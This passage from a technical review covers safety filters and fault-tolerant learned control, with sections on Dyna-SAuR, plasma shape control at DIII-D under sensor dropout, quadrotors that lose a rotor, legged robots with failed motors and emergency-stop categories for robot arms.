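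A failure probability of exactly zero also requires every possible disturbance to be small enough for the filter to handle. If gusts have no maximum strength, there may be no state from which a drone is certain to stay safe forever. Even a filter that works perfectly on a model of the machine can fail if the real machine behaves differently.

### Learning the filter and the policy together

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to build a safety filter without an existing simulator. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts from recorded data and a definition of failure. It trains seven networks to predict the machine's motion and treats their predictions as reliable only where the networks largely agree.

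A filter then trains entirely inside this model. It earns 1 point for every step that is both safe and predictable and loses 100 points for entering a failure state or a region where the model is uncertain. A small penalty discourages it from blocking more commands than necessary. The task policy then trains through the filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment, and loses reward whenever the filter changes its commands. The new data from the real environment make the model reliable over a wider region, so the next filter can allow more commands. The filter and policy then train again from scratch, and the cycle repeats.

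Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on two tasks, with ten training sessions per task. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a point near the end of its track, and Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per session. In the second, a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling over or jumping too high. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the three other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. It earned the highest rewards of the safe methods on the cart and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. A similar method with no safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

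These counts exclude the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints and took 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker. The comparison is fair because the other methods had equally long uncounted starts, but the totals do not describe learning from scratch on a real machine. At 50 commands a second, four million steps would take 22 hours. The walker's data came from a partly trained controller, with a random command at every other step, and a real robot driven that way would probably fall often. Logs from an existing controller could replace this stage if they covered enough different commands.

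The method also depends on the networks disagreeing wherever they are wrong. Networks trained to predict the motion of a pushed block failed to do this when the floor became slippery. Eisele and colleagues checked five successive cart models and found that errors were small at every tested point the networks classed as reliable, but the physics was the same in training and in the test. On the walker, the reliable region grew slowly and the reward stopped improving, which they list as a limitation.

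### Limits that really are averages

An average limit suits some quantities, such as wear. Suppose a valve lasts a million strokes and its owner wants it to last five years. That allows about 550 strokes a day on average, so 800 on a stormy day do no harm if calm days need only 400. A filter that capped every day at 550 strokes would restrict the controller on stormy days, when the plant needs more of them.

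With the reward measured in dollars, the multiplier λ settles at the extra profit from allowing one more valve stroke. If that profit is 2 cents and a new valve costs $10,000, or 1 cent per stroke over its life, the owner should allow more strokes and replace the valve sooner.

An energy limit can apply to average use or to every run. Limiting the average is enough for a factory, whose electricity bill depends on the monthly total. But a drone that uses 80% of its battery on an average flight will still crash if one flight needs more than a full charge. One remedy, which Tetteh and Fleming included among their stricter constraints, is to add the remaining budget to the state. The policy can then account for how much is left, and a filter could treat an empty battery as a failure state.

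Tolerable risk is a limit on an average. If an overflow has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the average cost per year is the frequency of overflows, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ means one overflow in 10,000 years. A constrained decision process can express this limit exactly, but the multiplier cannot enforce it, because training will almost certainly contain no overflows at such a low rate. The measured cost is then zero, and λ falls to zero as well. A filter can act before the first overflow because it uses a prediction, although engineers still have to estimate how often its sensors and model will fail. The same controller could use a filter to prevent overflows and a multiplier to limit valve wear, but the theorem of Oh and colleagues does not cover training with an average limit in addition to the filter.

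## Plasma control at DIII-D with missing sensors

A safety filter needs accurate readings, but sensor failures are common on fusion experiments. During recent sessions at DIII-D, a fusion machine in San Diego, 33 of the 114 magnetic sensors that a learned controller could have used were unavailable. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to tolerate such losses by masking a random selection of sensors in every training run. This is passive fault tolerance, since the controller stays the same whichever sensors fail.

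### Tokamaks and disruptions

DIII-D is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Coils around the vessel control the plasma's position and shape. A vertically stretched plasma holds its heat better, but any small movement up or down grows exponentially unless the coils counteract it. An experiment, called a discharge or shot, typically lasts four or five seconds at DIII-D.

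If control fails, the plasma may disrupt, rapidly losing confinement and releasing a large amount of energy inside the machine (Department of Energy, *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma*, 2025). A plasma that drifts up or down can also put severe electromagnetic loads on the structure. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, report that 38% of 251 discharges on this Chinese research machine ended in a disruption, and that vertical drift caused 77% of these. EXL-50U evidently survives disruptions, but Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, warn that even a few could irreversibly damage the inner surfaces of ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction.

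Controllers have to infer the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements. Each probe measures the field at one point, and each wire loop measures the magnetic flux passing through it. In DIII-D's conventional shape controller, isoflux, one program reconstructs the plasma's boundary from these readings, and another calculates the coil commands to move the boundary toward its target. According to Sorokin and colleagues, the reconstruction degrades unpredictably when sensors are missing, and staff have to adjust it by hand between shots for each new pattern of failures.

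### Limits inside and outside the policy

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced both stages with one neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The network read 34 loops, 38 probes and the coil currents, and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In a basic test, it kept the plasma boundary on target with a root-mean-square error of 0.75 cm.

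During training, a simulated run ended with a large negative reward as soon as the plasma or a coil crossed one of the machine's limits. These included limits on coil current and on the edge safety factor, which measures how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring and indicates how close the plasma is to instability. The same method steered the policy away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly, and from coil currents near zero, where the real power supplies sometimes got stuck.

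Such a limit is still only a penalty, and at 10,000 commands a second with a discount factor of 0.99, a violation more than 50 milliseconds ahead carries almost no weight. Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a separate protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

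On real machines, other controllers also handle some tasks. At TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. On EXL-50U, the policy controls the plasma's height only during a fixed window, then the ordinary system takes over again. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), who first used reinforcement learning for magnetic control at DIII-D, could switch their policy on late in a shot, when it would not interfere with other experiments. A separate loop that corrects the plasma's height 20,000 times a second could stay on while the policy ran. In their second shot, they turned this loop off after three seconds, and control did not get worse. For future power plants, they suggest treating any state outside the range covered in training as a failure that activates machine protection, which would make that range a safety envelope.

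An outside limit can also defeat a policy that has not trained with it. Seo and colleagues trained a policy at DIII-D to avoid tearing instability, in which magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break and reconnect. It is the leading cause of disruptions. A neural network trained on past discharges predicted the likelihood T, between 0 and 1, of a tear 25 milliseconds later. The policy's reward was

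R = β if T < k, and k − T otherwise,

where β is a normalised measure of plasma pressure and k is the highest acceptable likelihood. The policy set the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape, and the existing lower-level controllers carried out its commands.

Seo and colleagues ran one discharge at each of three thresholds. The plasma lasted until the planned end of its main phase with k at 0.5 and 0.7, but disrupted with k at 0.2, the most cautious setting. Their model could predict the tear 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy responded by commanding less beam power. But the power was already at a floor that the team had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. The training simulation did not include this floor, so the policy could not learn to act before reaching it. Adding the machine's externally imposed limits to the simulator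 is a fairly clear remedy for this failure, but one discharge per setting is too few to rank the thresholds.

### Hiding sensors during training

Subbotin and colleagues trained each controller for a fixed set of sensors, such as 48 probes and 30 loops. If the available sensors changed, they would have needed to train a new controller, which took up to a day. The policy of Sorokin and colleagues instead accepts readings from 71 probes and 43 loops, any of which may be missing. It also receives 20 coil currents, the plasma current and 11 numbers that describe the target shape.

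At the start of each simulated run, which lasts up to a second, a program drops each of the 114 magnetic channels with 30% probability and keeps the dropped channels hidden until the run ends. It replaces each dropped channel's reading with that channel's average from training, and multiplies the remaining standardised readings by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, to preserve the overall signal strength. The policy receives no list of the missing sensors, and there is no fault detector or backup controller. The policy also receives no earlier readings, so it cannot infer from them which sensors are missing, as some learned controllers can.

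Every quarter of a second the program chooses a new target from 120 plasma shapes recorded at DIII-D. The shape error is the average distance of eight points on the boundary from their targets. One of them is the x-point, where the boundary crosses itself and from which escaping particles flow towards the wall. An error of d centimetres earns a score of

2/(1 + 19^(d/8)),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.1 at 8 cm. The x-point also has a score of its own, and the reward gives more weight to whichever score is worse. The policy therefore gains little by matching the rest of the boundary while the x-point drifts.

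The network is also trained to estimate the errors at the eight points from the readings it has. Without this extra task, the mean shape error in simulation was 4.8 cm instead of 4.0 cm, and more runs ended early. The estimates also let engineers see what shape the network infers from its incomplete readings.

Sorokin and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on all 120 shapes, with the 33 sensors that were unavailable at DIII-D switched off. Its mean shape error was 4.1 cm. A policy trained with exactly those 33 missing achieved 3.4 cm, so tolerating other fault patterns added 0.7 cm, or about a fifth, to the error. The specialised policy would be of little use if a different sensor broke on the morning of an experiment, because training a replacement takes about 24 hours. The 0.7 cm increase applies to this one fault pattern. To find the increase when every sensor works, they would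 need to compare the policy with one trained and tested on the full set.

### Too little dropout and too much

When each of 114 channels drops out with probability p, the number missing has a mean of 114p and a standard deviation of √(114p(1 − p)). At 30%, the mean is 34 and the standard deviation is 5, so the real pattern, with 33 channels missing, is typical of the training. At 10%, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 3, so a run with 33 missing almost never occurs. The policy trained at 10% had a mean shape error of 5.4 cm on the real pattern.

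Training runs at 50% have 57 sensors missing, give or take 5. The resulting policy had a mean shape error of 3.9 cm, slightly better than at 30%, but for some target shapes the plasma lost its x-point and came to rest against the wall. The standard deviation of the x-point error across the 120 shapes was 15.4 cm, compared with 1.6 cm for the policy trained at 30%. Training at 70% led to the same problem, with a standard deviation of 18.2 cm.

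A likely reason is that a policy trained with at least half its sensors missing learns a coarser response. Having 33 missing is probably also as unfamiliar to it as to the policy trained at 10%, since it is used to more missing sensors and the 10% policy to fewer. In another test, the policies trained at 50% and 70% worked best with some sensors switched off, which fits this explanation. The best dropout rate therefore depends on how many sensors will be missing in operation, which engineers have to estimate before training.

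A separate comparison in the paper weakens the case for dropout. It included a policy trained without dropout, which had a mean error of 4.0 cm with the same 33 sensors missing. That is as good as the policy trained with 30% dropout and much better than the one trained with 10%, and the paper does not explain why. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to luck. The 33 missing sensors may also be ones that any policy can do without.

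The second result is that switching off about half the sensors at random raised the error of the policy trained at 30% to about 8.1 cm, roughly where the score falls to 0.1. When the half left on were the sensors to which the network's shape estimate was most sensitive, the error was 5.7 cm. The policy's tolerance therefore depends on which sensors fail as well as how many, so "arbitrary" in the paper's title is too strong.

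### Two discharges on the real machine

Sorokin and colleagues then ran the policy on DIII-D in two discharges. In shot 205576 it held the plasma in one position. In shot 205580 it held the plasma 2.5 cm further in and then moved the x-point inwards by 5 cm. They ran the same tasks in the training simulator and in GSevolve, an independent simulator where they could also test the isoflux controller. Each table entry gives the mean shape error and then the x-point error, in centimetres.

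| Task | Policy, training simulator | Policy, GSevolve | Policy, DIII-D | Isoflux, GSevolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205576, holding position | 4.02 / 1.03 | 4.50 / 2.76 | 3.41 / 6.91 | 1.87 / 1.04 |
| 205580, before the x-point moved | 4.19 / 1.47 | 3.42 / 2.50 | 2.58 / 2.80 | 2.73 / 1.42 |
| 205580, after the x-point moved | 5.59 / 2.08 | 3.73 / 2.63 | 3.16 / 4.15 | 2.65 / 2.76 |

The shape error was lower on the real machine than in either simulator, but the x-point error was higher. The largest gap was in shot 205576, where the x-point was 6.91 cm from its target and neither simulator had predicted more than 2.76 cm. The mean shape error barely reflects this, because it averages eight points and the x-point adds only 0.86 cm. The plasma kept its intended type of boundary throughout both shots.

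Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a constant offset. The conventional reconstruction's calibration absorbs such an offset, but a policy that uses the raw readings would respond to it. Subbotin and colleagues had already found a similar gap. Over 11 shots, their controllers typically placed the x-point within 0.4 cm horizontally but about 4 cm off vertically. They attributed this to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which training had not controlled. Neither group tested its explanation, so it is unclear whether better calibration or a better plasma model would close the gap.

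The network's own estimate of the boundary is also inconclusive. In shot 205576, its eight points lay an average of 1.43 cm from the laboratory's reconstructed boundary, within the reconstruction's usual uncertainty. But that average can hide an error of several centimetres at one point. The comparison also measured the distance from each point to the nearest part of the boundary, so an estimated x-point could be in the wrong place along the boundary and still count as accurate.

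Isoflux had a lower shape error than the policy in all three GSevolve tests, and a lower x-point error in two of them. Its designers had tuned it for this operating point, whereas the policy has to handle 120 shapes and many fault patterns. On DIII-D, the two controllers ran with different targets. Sorokin and colleagues did not remove the same sensors from isoflux, so they have not measured the policy's advantage over conventional control when sensors are missing. They also did not run a matching shot with more sensors, which would have shown how much the missing ones worsened control on the real machine.

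### Adapting to the plasma and to real-time readings

*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses two further differences between training and operation at DIII-D. The team trained policies to control how the plasma's rotation or electron temperature varies from centre to edge. Physics simulators do not model these quantities reliably, so the team instead used 25 neural networks trained on about 16,000 past discharges as the simulator.

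The same reading can require different commands depending on whether the plasma is still building up or has settled. The simulator networks have a memory that reflects such differences, and Sonker and colleagues gave the policy a compressed version of this memory, called the context, which lets it adapt during a shot. In simulation, the context improved the total reward for tracking rotation from −383 to −299, where zero would be perfect. A policy given the elapsed time instead of the context reached −316, so much of the benefit may have come from recognising the phase of the shot. In a second simulator with a different kind of network, however, adding the elapsed time made the policy worse, while the context still helped.

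The data from past discharges are also cleaner than what a controller receives, because analysts reconstruct them afterwards with slower, more accurate methods, while the control system has to use quick, noisy estimates. Sonker and colleagues trained a converter on about 5,000 discharges with both versions of the data. During policy training, it turned the clean data into realistic real-time readings, including their random errors. In simulated tests with such readings, a policy trained without the converter scored −1,032 on rotation, and one trained with it scored −405.

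The hardware results were mixed. In shot 206591, the root-mean-square error in rotation was 27 km per second, about 20% of the average target. In shot 206589, the root-mean-square error in electron temperature was 52% of the average target, and the plasma was on average 40% too hot. The temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took over. Sonker and colleagues call the two shots demonstrations. They ran only the complete system on hardware, so the evidence for its advantage over a simpler policy comes from simulation. They also say that their training does not yet include failed sensors or actuators.

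### Wrong readings and failures during a shot

In the rotation test, the measured rotation jumped just after the policy took over, which Sonker and colleagues attribute largely to measurement error. As on Qantas Flight 72, the controller responded correctly to a false reading. The policy cut the power of one set of heating beams to slow the plasma, slowed it too much and then had to speed it up again.

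Sensor dropout does not prepare a policy for a sensor that gives false readings, because a dropped channel always shows a harmless average value. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested a constant error in a simulation of a plasma the size of ITER's. Their policy had to hold the plasma's stored energy at 270 megajoules. When they added 50 megajoules to the reading, the policy adjusted the plasma until the false reading was back near 270, which left the true energy at about 223. When they subtracted 50, the true energy rose to about 318, or 18% above the target. They present the test as evidence that the policy responds to measurements instead of repeating memorised commands. The test does show this, but a policy that responds to measurements also passes a sensor's error on to the plasma.

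The policy of Sorokin and colleagues can treat a broken sensor as missing only after the sensor's reading has been replaced with the average. Staff at DIII-D identify the unavailable sensors in an inspection before the shot, so the policy doesn't need its own fault detector. The selection of sensors then stays fixed.

Sorokin and colleagues leave sensors that fail during a shot to future work. Their network has no memory, so once a failed channel is replaced by its average, the network would respond exactly as if that channel had been missing from the start. The transition is untested. Until the replacement happens, the network acts on a false reading, and its commands may jump when the average appears. There may be very little time to make the replacement. In the most stretched plasma that Degrave and colleagues controlled at TCV, an uncorrected vertical movement would have doubled about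 every half millisecond. Developers could test the transition in simulation by corrupting a channel partway through a run and varying the delay before the average replaces it.

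## Robots that lose a motor or a rotor

The policy at DIII-D could work without 33 magnetic sensors because the others gave it much of the same information. A broken motor, however, reduces the available force, and no controller can compensate if the remaining motors are too weak. Among controllers for robots that lose a motor, conventional methods are ahead on quadrotors, while most recent work on legged robots uses learning.

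### Hovering on two rotors

A quadrotor has a rotor at each corner of a square. The rotors on one diagonal turn clockwise and those on the other turn anticlockwise. By adjusting the four rotor speeds, the controller can independently set the total thrust, the tilt in two directions and the heading. If a rotor is lost, the controller has only three speeds to adjust and must give up control of one of these four quantities.

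A quadrotor that loses a rotor usually gives up control of its heading. As Lu and van Kampen recount, Freddi, Lanzon and Longhi proposed this approach, and Lippiello, Ruggiero and Serra proposed also switching off the opposite motor, whose lift would otherwise tip the craft over. The two rotors still running are on the same diagonal, so they balance each other's lift, but they turn in the same direction. Their combined reaction torque spins the body faster and faster until air resistance stops the increase. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) calls this state relaxed hovering. The craft can still hold its position and height, and it steers by slightly tilting its average direction of thrust.

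If each rotor can produce a thrust of at most T and the craft weighs W, two rotors can carry it only if 2T ≥ W. The original four must therefore have been able to lift at least twice the weight:

4T ≥ 2W.

The quadrotor analysed in *Octocopter Design* (2022) just meets this condition. It weighs 12.9 newtons, and its four rotors can produce 28.2 newtons of thrust. *Octocopter Design* calculates that losing any one rotor ends full control at hover, which includes control of heading. If the quadrotor gives up heading control and spins, two rotors can produce 14.1 newtons, 9% more than its weight.

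A craft this close to the limit can barely manoeuvre. To accelerate sideways without losing height, it has to tilt and still support its weight, so with a total available thrust F its greatest sideways acceleration, ignoring drag, is

g√((F/W)² − 1).

The quadrotor's maximum horizontal acceleration at constant altitude falls from 19 metres per second squared with four rotors to 4.2 with two. Hovering on two rotors also takes about 41% more power, because each has to turn √2 times as fast and power rises with the cube of speed. A battery with ten minutes of four-rotor hovering left would last about seven.

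*Stability and control of a quadrocopter* (Mueller and D'Andrea, 2014) gives solutions for losing one propeller, two opposite propellers or three, and reports experiments confirming the first two cases. By the same reasoning as above, a craft left with one rotor must have been able to lift at least four times its weight with all four working.

Adding rotors does not necessarily let an aircraft tolerate the loss of one. Michieletto, Ryll and Franchi show in *Control of Statically Hoverable Multi-Rotor Aerial Vehicles* that a standard six-rotor craft that loses a rotor cannot hover without spinning, although many people assume it can. Extra rotors also add structural weight and so reduce the payload, according to Robohub's *quadrocopter failsafe algorithm recovery after propeller loss*.

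### Detecting the failure and changing the controller

The craft must also detect the failure before it tips too far to recover. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, built a 1.15-kilogram quadrotor that detects a failure, identifies the failed rotor and adjusts its control. This is a form of active fault tolerance that uses no learning.

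The craft tests its motors and propellers separately. The software treats a motor as failed if it turns at no more than 20% of its commanded speed. A motor that has lost its propeller may still turn at the right speed, so the propeller test uses the craft's movement. It compares the forces that the measured motor speeds should produce with the forces implied by the craft's acceleration and rotation, then works out how much thrust each rotor is missing. It counts a rotor as failed if it is missing more than 80% of its maximum thrust. A hovering rotor normally works well below its maximum, so the missing thrust probably reaches 80% only after the controller has sped up the bare motor to compensate. During takeoff, when the craft has no height to lose, an abnormal sideways acceleration is enough to trigger the alarm.

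After the diagnosis, the model predictive controller sets the failed rotor's permitted thrust to zero and prioritizes tilt over heading. It plans one second ahead and replans 200 times a second. Engineers can account for a lost rotor just by changing a limit in the controller's calculation. The route planner also reduces its maximum acceleration, on the cautious assumption that only two rotors are providing thrust.

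Zhou and colleagues simulated figure-of-eight flights at 2 metres per second and compared their detector with an existing one, using the same controller for both. The new detector identified a lost propeller in 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.25 for the existing one, and saved 18 of 20 flights instead of 12. For a stopped motor, it took 0.03 seconds instead of 0.23 and saved all 20 flights instead of 14. Both detectors saved every flight when the craft was hovering, so the slower detection mattered mainly when the craft was moving.

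In a physical test, someone jammed a propeller with a wooden stick while the craft hovered at 1 metre. The craft detected the failure within 27 milliseconds but dropped 55 centimetres before it recovered, spinning almost twice a second. The same failure at 40 centimetres would probably have caused a crash, so the recoverable set for this fault has a minimum height, however quickly the fault is detected.

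With one propeller missing, the craft then flew for 67 seconds through a cluttered room while someone moved the obstacles. It also flew through a forest at 0.8 metres per second, where some gaps were less than a metre wide. A 360-degree laser scanner let it keep mapping while it spun, and four small plates on the landing gear slowed the spin. In the room tests the propeller was apparently off from the start, so these flights demonstrate navigation after a failure but not recovery from a failure that happens in flight near an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues leave strong wind and the loss of two rotors to future work.

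A false alarm would make the controller shut down a healthy rotor, which would remove heading control and about half the thrust. No false alarms occurred in the 80 simulated flights in hover and round the figure of eight, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as one in 27 flights.

### A proof and a learned policy in simulation

Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026), in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, prove that a craft with a dead rotor can stay on its path. Their controller uses the three remaining inputs to cancel two errors, which together measure how far the craft is from the path, and to control its speed along it. On a horizontal circle, for example, one error is the difference e between the actual and intended height. The controller chooses the thrust so that

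d²e/dt² = −3 de/dt − 2e.

If the height error e and its rate of change are both zero, they stay zero, so the craft keeps its height. An error of 1 metre that is initially not changing shrinks to about 10 centimetres in three seconds. The same method keeps the craft at the right distance from the centre of a circular path. In simulation, a 3-kilogram quadrotor lost a rotor while flying round a circle at 1.5 metres per second and stayed on the circle.

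The proof assumes a reliable fault detector and an instant change of controller. The craft of Zhou and colleagues took between 0.02 and 0.18 seconds to detect a failure, during which it would begin to tip. The theorem guarantees a return to the path from nearby states, but does not specify how near they have to be. It also sets no upper limit on thrust, so it covers a craft whose two remaining rotors cannot lift it. Kim criticised barrier functions for the same reason, that they leave out the machine's real limits.

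Learned control of a damaged quadrotor has progressed less. In *Mid-flight Propeller Failure Detection and Control of Propeller-deficient Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulated craft took off with a broken propeller and followed a change of waypoint. In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025), also working only in simulation, tried to keep a craft with three working rotors at a height of 100 metres, without controlling its horizontal position. After more than 130,000 training runs, a neural network kept the craft hovering for about 170 seconds, which was the full length of a run, so the test does not show how much longer it could have lasted.

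A slower method, which evaluated every possible command at each step, kept the craft hovering for 50 minutes according to the results and 10 according to the conclusion. It was rewarded for holding height when the spin was below 10 radians per second and for slowing the spin above that. The controller learned to shut off the two main lifting rotors briefly and run the third at full power, which slowed the spin but lost height that the craft then had to regain. These pulses may partly solve a problem created by the simulator, whose published equations leave out aerodynamic forces on the body. Air resistance held the spin of Zhou's real craft to about 11 radians per second without such pulses.

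Neither of Habib's methods has to detect the failure, because the quadrotor starts with only three working rotors. Habib and colleagues plan hardware tests and a comparison with conventional controllers. Until those are done, there is little reason to prefer a learned policy for this fault, since the equations for a quadrotor in calm air are simple and controllers based on them have already flown.

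### How a walking robot infers a dead motor

Legged robots are harder to model because their feet repeatedly make and break contact with uneven ground. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) reports that conventional methods typically need a separate model for each failure and a lot of tuning. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues instead trained one policy for Kyon, a 68-kilogram robot with four legs and 12 motors, to cope with the sudden loss of any one motor. Light robots can compensate for a fault with quick, forceful steps, but a robot this heavy has less strength to spare. When Kyon trots, each of the two legs on the ground carries about 34 kilograms. If one leg is out of use, a single leg sometimes carries all 68.

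The policy has no sensor that detects a loss of motor power, so it must infer the loss from its last three sets of readings, taken 20 milliseconds apart. Each set includes the joint angles, the difference between each angle and its commanded value, and the previous command. A healthy motor pushes its joint towards the commanded angle, but an unpowered joint swings freely, so the difference does not shrink as it should. It takes two readings to distinguish an unpowered joint from a healthy one that has only just received a command.

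Training uses a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and is not needed afterwards. The critic receives as input which motor has failed, and compresses this and other information hidden from the policy into 32 numbers. The policy learns both to earn reward and to produce the same 32 numbers from its own readings, so it can respond to a fault without explicitly identifying the failed motor.

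Performance improved greatly when the policy received two sets of readings instead of one, but adding more hardly helped. Gravina and colleagues conclude that changes over one step are enough to infer the hidden information. That information also includes each joint's speed, which the policy cannot measure directly, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to faults.

The policy also chooses how often the robot steps. After a knee failed, the robot stepped faster while one foot carried it and slower while two did. It often walked on three legs after a knee failure, but a leg with a failed hip motor could still help it walk. Gravina and colleagues trained the policy in simulation on stairs with steps 4, 8 and 12 centimetres high. At first, a faulty motor kept a quarter of its strength, and this fell gradually to zero as the robot learned to cope. The policy then handled stairs of a new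 size and 13-degree ramps in another simulator.

Gravina and colleagues tested 1,024 simulated robots per policy and measured how long they stayed up and how closely they followed commands, but did not report a success rate. They also cut the power to a rear knee of the real Kyon robot while it was walking on flat ground, and it kept walking. The policy takes a map of the ground's height as input, which the real robot could not produce, so the results for stairs and ramps come only from simulation.

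### Separate networks for separate faults

Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, make the diagnosis explicit. On a Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot, one network identifies the fault from the recent history. The controller then activates an "expert", a part of the policy trained for that fault. The four conditions are no failure, loss of the left front leg, loss of the left hind leg and loss of both hind legs. Without its hind legs, the robot drags its body along with its front legs, a movement very different from trotting.

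In simulation, the experts earned more reward than a single policy in all three fault conditions, and the gap was widest when both hind legs had failed. Small experts did about as well as a single network with layers four times as wide, though the system has to store several experts. Reward does not measure how often the robot falls. The real Go2 crossed rocks on four legs, dragged itself back over flat ground without using its hind legs, and crossed the rocks again on three. Turrisi and colleagues present this as a demonstration and do not report how often the diagnosis was wrong. A wrong diagnosis could be serious because it would put an expert in control of a robot in a condition it was not trained for.

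The method also needs much more simulation as the list of faults grows, because each expert learns only from robots with its own fault. Turrisi and colleagues simulated about 4,096 robots for each of the four conditions. A 12-motor robot has 79 conditions, counting the healthy one and every single and double motor failure, so covering them all at the same rate would take more than 320,000 simulated robots.

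### Faults that training or the model left out

The best evidence on unfamiliar faults comes from *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Go2 carrying a robotic arm to cope with one weakened or powerless leg motor, then tested it with a locked joint, a fault it had not trained on. One network estimates the probability that each joint is faulty, and another limits how far the body may lean to help the arm. The robot had to pick an object off the floor and place it on a table. Each combination of fault and table height had 20 real trials. The entries give the number of trials in which the robot stayed up, then the number in which it placed the object.

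| Table height | Weakened motor | Powerless motor | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

The robot stayed up in 50 of 60 trials with a locked joint and 55 of 60 with a powerless motor, a difference that could be due to chance. It may have coped because both faults produce a similar signal, in that the joint does not follow its commands. An unfamiliar fault is also not necessarily harder, since a locked knee can still carry weight while a powerless one folds. The joints in Zhong and colleagues' examples also differ between the faults, so the results may partly reflect differences between hips and knees. In simulation, the robot survived 67 to 69% of trials with a single powerless knee motor and 88 to 90% with a single powerless hip motor.

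How a fault is simulated can matter as much as which fault it is. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, trained a network to estimate how much strength each joint has left. On flat ground, a simulated Go2 with this estimate earned twice the reward of one trained on the same faults without it. But for their walking robots, the simulation weakens a joint by shrinking its commanded movement away from a default pose. A joint with no strength left therefore holds that pose firmly instead of going limp, so the results are weak evidence of how the policy would handle a real loss of power. The policy also failed to beat one with no fault training in about 16% of the conditions tested on Cassie, a two-legged robot.

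An engineer can tell from a conventional controller's equations which faults it covers. Al Lawati and Akhtar's equations describe one rotor that has failed completely. They do not describe a rotor that has lost half its thrust, which Zhou's controller would probably treat as a healthy rotor in unusual conditions. Engineers cannot read a learned policy's coverage in the same way. Gravina's policy will turn any history into 32 numbers and a command, and Turrisi's will choose one of its experts even if none fits. Either may work on a new fault, as the locked joints suggest, but neither is designed to detect that the fault is new. Developers could add a separate check that compares the robot's predicted and actual movement after the diagnosis and stops the robot if they still differ.

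### Whether to keep moving

A quadrotor in the air cannot simply stop, so some control after a failure is nearly always safer than none. That does not mean the craft should finish its job. *Fail-Safe Controller Architectures for Quadcopter with Motor Failures* (2020) aims to bring the craft back and land it, and *Path Planning and Controlled Crash Landing of a Quadcopter* (2018) treats the failure as a crash to be managed. Zhou's craft continues to its next waypoint, but it has less thrust, a shorter battery life and no tested response to another failure, so landing at the nearest clear spot would usually be safer. Over a crowd, though, flying a little further could prevent an injury.

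A four-legged robot, unlike a humanoid, can usually lower its body to the ground and switch off. Continuing is safer only where stopping creates a hazard, such as halfway up a staircase or in the path of a vehicle. Turrisi and colleagues have planetary exploration in mind, where nobody can repair the robot. Letting it drag itself along on two legs protects the mission, and no person is at risk whether it continues or stops.

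The rewards in these studies do not include the choice of whether to stop. Gravina's policy earns points for following the operator's speed command, so it keeps walking on a dead knee for as long as it is commanded to. Someone else has to decide to stop, and the policy's 32 numbers do not show them that anything is wrong. The explicit diagnoses of Turrisi and Zhong could trigger a warning or a lower speed limit. Zhong's posture module already trades some performance for safety. At the 90-centimetre table, five of the 14 robots that stayed upright with a locked joint did not place the object, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the limit on how far the body could lean.

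A policy that compensates for a fault so well that nobody notices it can increase the risk from a second fault. Suppose each of a robot's 12 motors fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and the policy can cope with one failure but not two. If the robot finishes a one-hour job after the first failure and then goes for repair, the chance that another motor fails during that hour is about 0.1%. If the first failure goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours of operation, the chance of another during that time is 67%.

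## Stopping a humanoid robot that must balance

A humanoid that loses power mid-stride falls over, possibly onto someone. It is safe only while its motors, sensors and balancing software keep it standing, whereas safety standards for machinery were developed for machines that become harmless without power.

### Emergency stops on an ordinary robot arm

An industrial robot arm has a fixed base and brakes in its joints. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop it, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains for the company's own arms:

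- In a Category 0 stop, the controller cuts the power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path.
- In a Category 1 stop, the arm brakes under power along its path and loses power once it stands still.
- In a Category 2 stop, the arm brakes under control and keeps its power afterwards.

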